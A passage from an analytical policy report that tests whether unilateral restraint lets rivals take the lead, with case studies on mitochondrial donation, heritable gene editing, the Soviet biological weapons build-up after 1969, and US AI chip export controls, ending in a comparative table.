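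Britain therefore has a small lead in a field the United States chose to leave. It has more experience of treating mitochondrial disease this way than any other country and a regulator experienced in licensing it, but the number of patients is tiny and the methods are public. If Congress dropped the clause, American clinics would need several years for trials and approval, but they would not have to rediscover the technique. The British programme has not given Britain a wider lead in reproductive medicine or genetics. The loss falls mainly on American families at risk of passing on the disease.

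### Heritable gene editing after 2018

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins could pass the changes on to their children. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as dangerous and medically unnecessary, since doctors have much simpler ways to prevent a father from passing on HIV. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made such work a specific crime.

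By the end of 2025, no team had reported another birth from an edited embryo, apart from a third child from He's own project. This counts against the claim that rivals always fill a gap, because the means to take over were widely available. Many laboratories can use CRISPR, and thousands of clinics can implant embryos. At least one scientist also wanted to do it. In June 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to implant edited embryos, first to prevent HIV infection and then to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called such use premature, and Rebrikov did not go ahead.

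The case shows that rivals do not always fill a gap, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they usually do. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none explicitly permitted them, so most potential rivals were also restrained. Demand was small too, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, which is safer than editing. A secret attempt could also have gone unnoticed, although He Jiankui's motive was largely fame, which secrecy would have prevented.

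Commercial interest has since grown. In 2025, an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. It said it would not try to start a pregnancy until the research supported one. The spending clause that blocks mitochondrial donation also prevented it from getting permission to try in the United States.

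## Biological weapons: checking whether restraint caused a rival's build-up

After 2018, few people wanted to continue editing embryos, and the one scientist who had done it wanted fame. With a weapons programme, a government provides the money and has every reason to keep the work hidden. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and a treaty banned them in 1972, yet the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. This case fits the fear of a cheating rival better than any other. Historians don't doubt that the build-up happened, although Russia now denies it, but they are much less sure that American restraint caused it.

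### The renunciation and the treaty

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and confine its research to defence, such as immunisation. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he also backed a British draft treaty and hoped that other nations would "follow suit". The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities to other uses.

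The directive behind the announcement, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, still allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. Such an exception is hard to avoid, because designing a defence depends on understanding the weapon, but it left room for suspicion about what American laboratories were doing.

The British draft would have banned research on the weapons and provided for on-site verification. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty at first and changed its mind in 1971. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators then removed both provisions from the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons,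 but assigned no one to verify compliance.

American restraint was unilateral until the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, after which it was mutual in law but unverified. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, so it had already decided to break the treaty when it signed.

### The size of the programme and its discovery

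Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with the biological weapons expert Raymond Zilinskas, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to start mass production if a major war seemed likely. Other estimates are similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* gives about fifty centres, some of which also did other work, and *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives five military facilities and nearly 50 others.

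These figures are a better measure of the organisation's size than of its weapons output. Many of the institutes also did civilian or defensive work as cover. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013), one institute had a staff of 4,200, of whom only 30 were cleared to know that the work was offensive, though many others must have guessed.

Western governments knew little of this for almost two decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgement that American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". Western governments learned much more after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. The United States and Britain protested privately the following spring, and raised the matter with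 Soviet leaders up to 15 times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it.

In 1992, a second senior official defected and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) reports that internal papers, which later became public, showed that Soviet leaders had debated how to keep up the deception. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia again claimed that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

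### The programme before 1969

The Soviet programme began in 1928, when hardly any other country had one, and was 41 years old when Nixon made his announcement. It grew after the Second World War as Soviet officials learned about the Japanese and American programmes. American restraint therefore cannot explain why the programme existed, but it might explain why the programme expanded after the announcement.

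By the late 1960s, the Soviet programme was "treading water", according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). One of the programme's scientists later claimed that military commanders had considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons were far superior. Soviet biology was also backward, because until 1964 the country's leaders had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics.

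Two years after the United States stopped its biological weapons programme, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own, which had been close to failure. This timing suggests that restraint caused the build-up, but Soviet interest had begun to revive before the United States stopped. In August 1967, the Soviet leadership reviewed what it saw as a successful American programme in chemical and biological warfare and ordered corresponding preparations. The decree is still secret, so its effect is unknown, but it was a response to American activity, not restraint. Genetic engineering also emerged in the early 1970s and gave the Soviet Union a new reason to invest, whatever the Americans did.

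Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. On the day he renounced biological weapons, Nixon promised only that the United States would not use chemical ones first, and the country kept its arsenal. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet general quoted by Zilinskas, considered chemical weapons relatively unimportant, but said that the Soviet Union could not concede superiority in them and matched everything the Americans had. In the same period, the Soviet Union rushed to develop intercontinental missiles because its General Staff believed that the United States was ahead. It thus built up weapons that the Americans kept as well as those they gave up. Nobody can compare the rates of growth, because the biological programme's records are secret, but that programme could plausibly have expanded without the renunciation.

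### Why the Soviet Union expanded it

The records of the decision remain closed. Most of what historians know comes from former scientists who never saw the top-level discussions, so any account of the motives is partly guesswork.

The best-documented motive is the ambition of Soviet biologists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who had influence with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted to catch up with Western molecular biology. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the new techniques were vital for biological weapons and national defence. Pasechnik knew of the memorandum only from friends. Ovchinnikov is also said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named him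 as the most influential advocate. His main ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the old programme, who had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless.

Many people in the programme also heard that the Americans had never stopped. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists so in compulsory briefings. In August 1972, a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories and its leader complained that the visit was superficial, but the Soviet Union had decided to expand its programme months earlier. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped, but did not necessarily pass it on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get funding.

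American agencies may have encouraged the false belief. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to pass on the lie that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) discusses whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012).

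The timing fits, since the Soviet leadership approved the wider expansion within months, but there is no direct evidence of a link. According to the University of Maryland slides, no Soviet informant had ever heard of the American operation, and no account of the scientists' memorandum mentions it. Leitenberg also found no reference to it in the Central Committee papers he obtained, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the lack of a reference proves little about a decision made in 1971.

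One motive does fit the race argument. The slides list the end of the American programme as an opportunity for the Soviet Union "to gain unilateral advantage". They cite Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, as evidence of cynical deception by the Soviet leadership. However, the six factors Zilinskas names behind the decision do not include the American renunciation. One is the General Staff's hope that the new weapons would tip the balance in a war with the United States or China. He also suggests that the renunciation may have helped the Soviet sceptics, because Washington had concluded that the weapons were not militarily useful.

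To sort these motives, it helps to ask whether each would have existed if the United States had openly kept its programme:

| Motive | If the American programme had continued | Implies that restraint caused the build-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Money for molecular biology | Scientists would have wanted it as much, and found it easier to get | No |
| Belief that the Americans had not stopped | The belief would have been true | No |
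| American deception | Soviet leaders would have had a real programme to react to | No, because the lie hid the restraint |
| Superiority over the United States and China | The military would still have wanted it | Mostly no |
| Sole possession of a weapon the Americans had given up | The motive would have disappeared | Yes |

The second motive contradicts the last, but different people may have held them. A leader who knew that the Americans had stopped could have seen a chance to get ahead, and used the story of a secret American programme to persuade those who did not know.

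Restraint may therefore have made the expansion more attractive to a few top leaders, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the scientists' lobbying. The substitution premise remains unresolved because nobody can estimate what either country would have built otherwise.

Premise 3, that the rival gains the lead, holds. The Soviet Union had the most advanced capability for about two decades. But it did not need to expand its programme to get ahead, because once the United States had ended its own offensive programme, even the stagnant Soviet programme of 1969 would have led.

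### What the lead was worth

American officials had expected to lose very little by giving up biological weapons, because they considered them nearly useless and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In October 1969, the staff of the National Security Council summarised a review of the weapons for the White House. They described biological weapons as hard to control, unreliable and probably redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Retaliating with them would also be too slow to be effective, since a country would first have to notice that it was under attack and then wait for its own weapons to infect people. Every agency, with the possible exception of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed keeping a full capability.

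The Soviet Union got little visible benefit from its lead. No one is known to have used its weapons during the Cold War, according to a news story excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The story also describes plans to spread disease among Americans who survived a nuclear war. But Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and concluded that the targets must have been in Europe. Some former scientists thought the target was China. They had no access to war plans, so the range of the delivery systems is better evidence than their recollections, though it doesn't show what the military hoped to build later.

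The genetically modified weapons that had justified the expansion came too late to matter. They were not ready for use until about 1990, when the Soviet Union was already destroying its older stocks. Secrecy further limited their value, because they could not deter an enemy who did not know about them.

The programme's best-known victims were Soviet citizens. In 1979, an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed dozens of people when the wind carried anthrax spores over parts of the city and six villages. The authorities closed the plant and moved its work to Kazakhstan. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente. In the late 1980s, a Soviet official was still presenting a false account of the accident at treaty meetings in Geneva and in the United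 States.

The programme was dangerous despite its lack of military use. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack, so the Soviet lead could have been disastrous in a European war. The danger also outlasted the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia dismantled, as well as concerns about the security of Russia's collections of dangerous microbes.

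### Does the case prove that rivals exploit unverified restraint?

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who briefed senators on these weapons in 1969, argued in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* that the United States could have an important and possibly decisive effect on whether other countries held back. Its example failed with the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Critics of unilateral restraint can fairly point out that the Soviets saw their main competitor disarm, signed a treaty promising to do the same, and expanded their programme anyway. The University of Maryland slides conclude that, without verification, a state can cheat successfully for 18 years. Zilinskas lists the good prospect of keeping the programme secret among the six reasons for the Soviet decision.

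This is strong evidence against relying on a rival's unverified promise, including one about AI, but weaker evidence against the American renunciation itself. If the United States had kept its weapons, both countries would most likely have had large programmes, since the 1967 decree and the chemical build-up both suggest that the Soviet Union followed American activity. Leitenberg also notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a visible forerunner in the American programme. A longer American programme would have given Soviet scientists more to copy.

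Defenders of the race argument could reply that an American biological arsenal would at least have deterred a Soviet attack. The National Security Council staff had thought the weapons' value as a deterrent highly doubtful, and no attack came after the United States gave them up. But the United States still had nuclear weapons, so its experience doesn't show that a country can safely give up its only means of defence.

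Verification might have exposed the cheating sooner, but it might not have stopped it. When Western inspectors first visited Soviet sites in 1991, their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing. Further visits to civilian sites from 1992 to 1994 confirmed Western suspicions, but the Russian military kept its laboratories closed by arguing over procedures and demanding access to American medical laboratories abroad. In 1995, the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol to add verification, but the effort collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

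## Chip export controls: separating lost sales from lost leadership

Since 2022, the US government has limited which AI chips American companies may sell to China, but those companies remain free to design better ones and sell them in most other countries. Unlike the 1969 decision to stop US work on biological weapons, these controls deny technology to another country without stopping America's own work, so the case cannot show who would take over research that America had stopped.

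Amodei's plan relies on export controls, and there are now several years of evidence on how well they work. That evidence also shows how quickly Chinese industry can build replacements when it has customers and government support. A quick response would suggest that China could be a strong rival during an American pause, although a pause would give it less reason to respond.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

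AI companies train and run their models on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The most advanced chipmaking machines come mainly from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, so the United States and its allies can restrict both the chips and the machines.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
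| August 2022 | The United States requires licences to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators to China |
| October 2022 | It extends the controls to other advanced computing chips and to chipmaking machines, and stops Americans from helping to develop certain advanced chips in China without a licence |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of some chipmaking machines |
| November 2023 | The United States tightens its limits on chips and machines and extends them to more countries, to prevent resale to China |
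| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory, which accelerators need, and blacklists about 140 firms |
| April–July 2025 | It blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then agrees to allow it again |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The United States begins to review H200 applications case by case |
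| During 2026 | China restricts imports of the H200 and steers buyers towards Chinese chips |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the American measures in more detail. It dates the memory controls and the 140 blacklistings to November 2023, which appears to be a mistake. It also explains that under the American rules, a foreign firm that uses American technology to make a restricted product may also need a licence.

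CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a November 2024 think tank analysis, traces the current policy to narrower controls that began in April 2018, when the Trump administration stopped sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. In 2019, the administration persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to export an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits, to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

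By 2026, US policy had changed so much that Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). But Beijing did not want to depend more on American technology. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced a halt to shipments without explaining it.

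Chinese import limits and American export limits both kept Nvidia's chips out of China in 2026, so the American controls do not account for all of that year's lost sales.

### Nvidia's falling share in China

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the main suppliers. The numbers marked "about" are calculated from the shares, which imply a total of roughly 2 million chips.

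| Supplier | Share, January–June 2026 | Accelerators shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (owned by Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | about 380,000 |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, when they must have been about 1.2 million. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

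These figures are hard to reconcile with reports from the same months that Nvidia's sales in China had stalled. In June, ABC News reported estimates from the investment research firm Bernstein that Nvidia and Huawei each held about 40% of the market in 2025. Bernstein forecast that Nvidia would fall to around 8% in 2026 and Huawei would reach 50%. Other analysts expected Chinese chips to supply 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

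On IDC's count, Nvidia could hardly end the year with an 8% share. It shipped 678,000 chips in the first half, so even if it shipped none after June, total shipments in China would have to reach about 8.5 million accelerators for the year, more than four times the first-half total. Either Bernstein's forecast was wrong or Bernstein was measuring something else, such as the value of official sales.

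The most likely explanation is that people who said sales had stalled meant the H200, while IDC counted every Nvidia accelerator. IDC did not break down the 34% share by product or say whether it included the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia is not allowed to sell those newer, more powerful chips to China, so any in the count probably arrived by smuggling or through other countries. The H200 also had some sales after IDC's period ended. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China between late July and late October.

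Huang's 95% figure is less reliable than IDC's. He gave no source, was lobbying to loosen the controls, and may have had a narrower market in mind. But Nvidia has clearly lost a large share of its Chinese business.

Nvidia has not lost its lead in the world market. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter, up 110% in a year, so the $2.4 billion from China was about 2% of the total. Huang has complained that the controls forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. If that is a yearly figure, the market is worth $12.5 billion a quarter. Winning all of it would have added about $10 billion, less than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The downward spiral that BCG predicted for American chipmakers has not happened to Nvidia.

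### How much of the gap Huawei filled

Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators to China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Huawei's increase was therefore at most 0.51 times Nvidia's decrease. This is not a true substitution ratio, because the previous year's figures are not a measure of what the companies would have shipped in 2026 without the controls. If it were, 0.51 would be just enough to confirm the substitution premise.

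Demand for accelerators was growing fast, so both companies would probably have sold more in an open market. If Huawei would have added 100,000 chips anyway, its extra output is 170,000 and the ratio falls to 0.32. If Nvidia would also have grown from 1.2 million to 1.5 million, its loss is about 820,000 and the ratio falls to 0.21. Counting the gains of the smaller Chinese suppliers would raise the ratio, but IDC's published shares do not show how large those gains were.

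The controls were also in force in both years. The United States had blocked the H20 in April 2025, so Nvidia's sales were already lower than they would otherwise have been. A sound estimate would have to start before August 2022 and separate out the effect of Beijing's import limits. Until someone makes one, the best description is that Chinese suppliers have filled part of the gap.

### What market shares leave out

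Market share shows who sells the chips but not whether buyers have enough of them. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China told ABC News that demand in China still exceeded supply. During a shortage, Huawei can gain customers while Chinese AI companies as a group have less computing power than they would have had with Nvidia's chips. For a pause, the amount of computing power each country has matters more than who sold it.

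Counting chips also ignores differences in their performance. According to analysts cited by ABC News, Huawei's best commercial series, the Ascend 950, is by some measures roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. But the H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which is two generations behind the American frontier. Nvidia has since released Blackwell and begun shipping its successor, Vera Rubin. Huawei partly makes up for this gap by linking thousands of chips into clusters.

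Manufacturing limits how fast Huawei can grow, so it could design better accelerators and still be unable to make enough of them. It has to rely on chips made in China, where factories cannot buy EUV machines. China is trying to build its own equipment, but in 2023 Chinese firms supplied only 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought, by CSIS's estimate, or 15% by Bernstein's. Nearly all of what they supplied was for older types of chip. Huawei's accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, without which they would spend much of their time waiting for data, and the 2024 controls made that memory harder for Chinese firms to buy from abroad.

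The suppliers also differ in what customers use their chips for. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Chinese suppliers had more than half the market in July but that Nvidia still led in training the most capable models. The market share is consistent with IDC's figures, since the five named Chinese suppliers had 47% and some of the others were also Chinese. Nvidia's lead in training matters more for the race to build frontier AI. A chip that is good enough to run a finished model may be a poor choice for training a new one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

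Chinese companies rent some of their computing power abroad, so it does not appear in the Chinese market. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, has served Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The American rule of November 2026 requires foreign data centres that serve companies in China to identify their end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule would bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Before the rule, a Chinese company could legally train a model on American chips that it was not allowed to import.

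### The effect on trade

Bonnet and colleagues made the most careful attempt to isolate the controls' effect on trade. They used monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. The figures cover 32 product categories, including chips, the wafers they are made on and chipmaking machines.

Their method extends the difference-in-differences comparison used for stem cells:

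1. They measured how exports of restricted products to China changed after the controls.
2. They subtracted the change in exports of the same products to other countries, which removes shifts in world demand.
3. They did the same for semiconductor products that the controls left alone, and subtracted that result, which removes changes affecting all such trade with China.

Suppose exports of a restricted machine to China rise by 50% and to other countries by 10%, while exports of an unrestricted machine rise by 15% and 5% respectively. Exports to China grow by 40 percentage points more than exports elsewhere for the restricted machine and 10 points more for the unrestricted one, so the controls account for about 30 points.

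| Exporter | Restricted chips to China | Restricted machines to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −22% (weak evidence) | No significant change |
| European Union | No significant change | +139% |
| Japan | −16% (weak evidence) | +65% |
| Singapore | +37% | +94% |
| Taiwan | −26% | −38% |
| South Korea and Malaysia | No significant change | No significant change |

The six other economies' combined exports of restricted types of machine rose by 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The estimated increase fell to 37% when Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, but it remained statistically significant. Exports began to rise substantially about eight months after the controls took effect. The six economies' chip exports rose only slightly at first, and had fallen well below the expected level by the end of the period.

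American exports of machines to China did not fall significantly, so there was no measurable loss for European and Japanese firms to replace. The substitution ratio cannot be calculated when the loss is close to zero. European and Japanese sales did rise, but most of the increase seems to have been extra buying rather than sales taken from American firms.

Stockpiling explains much of it. Chinese firms expected tighter controls, including from Japan and the Netherlands, and bought machines while they still could. According to CSIS, the heads of two Dutch equipment makers, ASML and ASM, told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases and would soon buy less. The three largest American equipment makers also sold more in China, where their revenue grew faster than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. Much of their older equipment remained legal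 to export.

The companies that gained from the surge were in allied countries, so it did not transfer leadership to China. However, it made the controls less effective at denying China chipmaking machines. China's total imports of these machines nearly doubled between December 2022 and December 2023, and the machines can make chips for years. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that coordinated controls may work better. Taiwan's exports to China fell, which fits this conclusion because its chip industry is closely tied to American customers and technology.

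The study is much weaker evidence about AI accelerators than about machines. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so chips that go straight from there to China count as Taiwanese exports, and the 22% fall in American exports does not include them. The trade categories also group accelerators with ordinary processors, which the controls mostly did not restrict. The data end before the memory controls of December 2024 and the H200 decision, so the study measures only the early effects of a policy that has since changed several times.

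### Two views of Chinese self-reliance

Critics of the controls argue that they pushed China into making what it used to buy. There is good evidence that the controls changed thinking in China. After the United States cut off ZTE in 2018, Chinese leaders called it a turning point, and the central government told local governments to do everything in their power to promote the chip industry. Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman, said it had shown that China could not compete without its own chips and operating systems. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, which occupied more than 800 staff at the company and its suppliers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear of future ones.

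Bonnet and colleagues also cite research that found that blacklisted Chinese companies that had relied on American imports became more innovative, while their American suppliers became less innovative. This is the most direct evidence for the critics' view. But Washington may tend to blacklist the companies that are advancing fastest, which would probably have innovated more than others anyway.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was already committed to self-reliance. CSIS traces the goal to a national science plan of 2006. In September 2015, the Chinese government published a detailed roadmap that called for Chinese products to replace most imports in key industries by 2025. It included targets for chipmaking machines:

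- half of the equipment for 90–32 nanometre chips, an older type, to be Chinese before 2020
- 30% of the equipment for more advanced 20–14 nanometre chips to be Chinese before 2025
- a Chinese EUV machine before 2030

China was also funding its chip industry before the broad controls. A state investment fund put about $20 billion into the industry in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019. The equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, a year before the controls.

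CSIS adds that China made its greatest progress in industries that the United States never restricted. China now dominates the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, and its electric car makers are among the strongest in the world. Foreign companies helped in both cases. Tesla, for example, brought more than 60 Chinese suppliers into its global supply chain, and many of its early Chinese employees later moved to local competitors.

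### Testing both views against the counterfactual

Solar cells and electric cars show that China can build a leading industry without being provoked by export controls, so controls are not necessary for self-reliance. But they are a weak comparison group for judging whether controls speed up progress, because both are much easier to make than advanced chips, as CSIS acknowledges. The United States chose to restrict the technologies that China would find hardest to copy, so slow progress in those fields does not prove that the controls failed to speed it up. A fair comparison would need an equally difficult technology that the United States had not restricted.

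Comparing the same industry over time avoids this problem. CSIS found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the 2022 controls, with a slight slowdown from about 2021. If those controls had accelerated the industry, spending should have grown faster afterwards. But ZTE and the fear of further controls had already affected the years just before 2022, so those years do not show what China would have done without any controls. The surge in imports may also have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese machines. The figures also leave out Huawei's own equipment subsidiaries, where a response to the controls would be most likely.

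Production data give a clearer answer for ordinary chips. China's share of world output rose by as much as 18 percentage points in 2023, according to data used by Bonnet and colleagues. Factories take years to plan and build, so most of this growth must have come from decisions made before October 2022. Bonnet and colleagues attribute it to long-planned state investment. The controls also targeted advanced chips, so production of older types could keep growing.

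CSIS found that the controls also reversed Chinese progress in flash memory and smartphone chip design, although it did not know how long the setbacks would last. Before October 2022, foreign equipment makers trained their Chinese customers, helped them solve production problems and sometimes did research for them on advanced chips. The controls stopped much of this help, which made it harder for Chinese companies to learn how to replace foreign technology, even though the controls had made them more eager to do so.

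For accelerators, finding customers is a separate problem from making better chips. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy from Huawei, because Nvidia's chips were better and the companies' engineers already knew how to use them. Once the best Nvidia chips were unavailable, Huawei had customers who would buy a weaker product and help improve it. The controls very probably gave Huawei this business earlier than it could have won it in open competition. China's government might eventually have forced companies to switch anyway, as its 2015 roadmap implied, but the first broad controls came before Beijing restricted the H200.

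When the United States began approving the H200 in 2026, its approval alone could not restore Nvidia's position in China, because Beijing was by then holding back imports. Sales should have recovered if Chinese companies had turned to Huawei only because they could not get Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies did want to buy the H200. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that the two companies received some when Beijing loosened its limits, but Beijing kept most of the chips out.

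Both defenders and critics of the controls can cite this result. Defenders can say that Beijing always intended to replace Nvidia and would have done so whatever the United States did. Critics can say that years of American controls taught Beijing not to depend on Nvidia, and that the lesson outlasted the controls. The 2015 roadmap supports the view that Beijing already had this goal, and the reaction to ZTE supports the view that American restrictions made it more urgent. Neither shows how much sooner China will be able to mass-produce frontier accelerators as a result.

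China has not taken the lead on the measures that matter most to the race argument. Its suppliers have gained a large share of their home market, but Nvidia still leads in the most advanced chips and in frontier training. This could change if China builds a working EUV machine, because the shortage of advanced manufacturing equipment would then limit Huawei less. China's official target for a working machine is 2030, although Bernstein concluded in 2024 that China might miss its equipment targets even while beating those for chip design and manufacturing.

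## Comparing the cases: what decided whether rivals filled the gap

The table below compares the cases, including the chip controls, in which a country or scientists in several countries held back. Human insulin has its own row because federal safety rules slowed two American teams but barely restricted a third, so it tests the argument as it applies to companies rather than countries.

| Case | Type of restraint | Duration | Did rivals produce more? | Did the restraint cause it? | Did leadership move? | Did the change last? | Evidence |
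|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells (US) | Limit on federal funding | 2001–2009 | Yes | Little sign of it, except perhaps in making new lines | No | Any American shortfall shrank after 2003 | Good on leadership, mixed on cause |
| Encryption (US) | Limit on export sales | 1990s, mostly lifted in 2000 | Yes | Yes in European internet banking, unmeasured elsewhere | Only in niches | Mostly not | Good on leadership, poor on lost sales |
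| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary pause that foreign scientists joined | 1974–1976 | No, they paused too | Does not apply | No | Does not apply | Good on leadership, none on substitution |
| Human insulin (US) | Strict safety rules for natural human DNA | 1976 to the end of the race in 1978 | Yes, one American company | Partly | Yes, between American teams | Yes | Good, but historians dispute the cause |
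| GM crops (EU) | Halt on approvals, then strict rules | Since 1998 | Yes | Very little | Partly, in field research | Yes | Fair |
| Mitochondrial donation (US) | Permission requirement, then a bar on applications | Since 2001 | Yes, in Britain | No | Yes, a small British lead | So far | Fair, with few patients |
| Heritable gene editing | Prohibition in most countries | Studied from 2018 to 2025 | No known births outside He Jiankui's project | Does not apply | No | Does not apply | Fair, since secret attempts are possible |
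| Biological weapons (US) | End of the offensive programme | Since 1969 | Yes | Unresolved | Yes | About two decades | Strong on the build-up, weak on its cause |
| AI chips (US) | Limit on sales to China | Since 2022 | Yes | Partly | Not at the frontier | Too early to tell | Fair, with no clean baseline |

Rivals produced more in most of these cases, but only a few offer good evidence that the restraint was the reason. The effects are clearest in encryption, insulin and chips. The encryption and chip restraints limited sales. German banks and Chinese internet companies already had money to spend on a product but could no longer buy the American version, so Brokat and Huawei had ready customers. When a government limited research instead, no customers were left looking for a new supplier, and foreign laboratories had little more reason to work on the subject than before.

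Leadership, by contrast, moved between countries mainly when the restrained party gave up the work itself for many years, as the United States did with biological weapons and mitochondrial donation, and as Europe largely did with field research on GM crops. In those cases, rivals could get ahead without speeding up. Insulin is an exception. The lead shifted within two years because the three teams were so close to the same goal that a small delay was enough.

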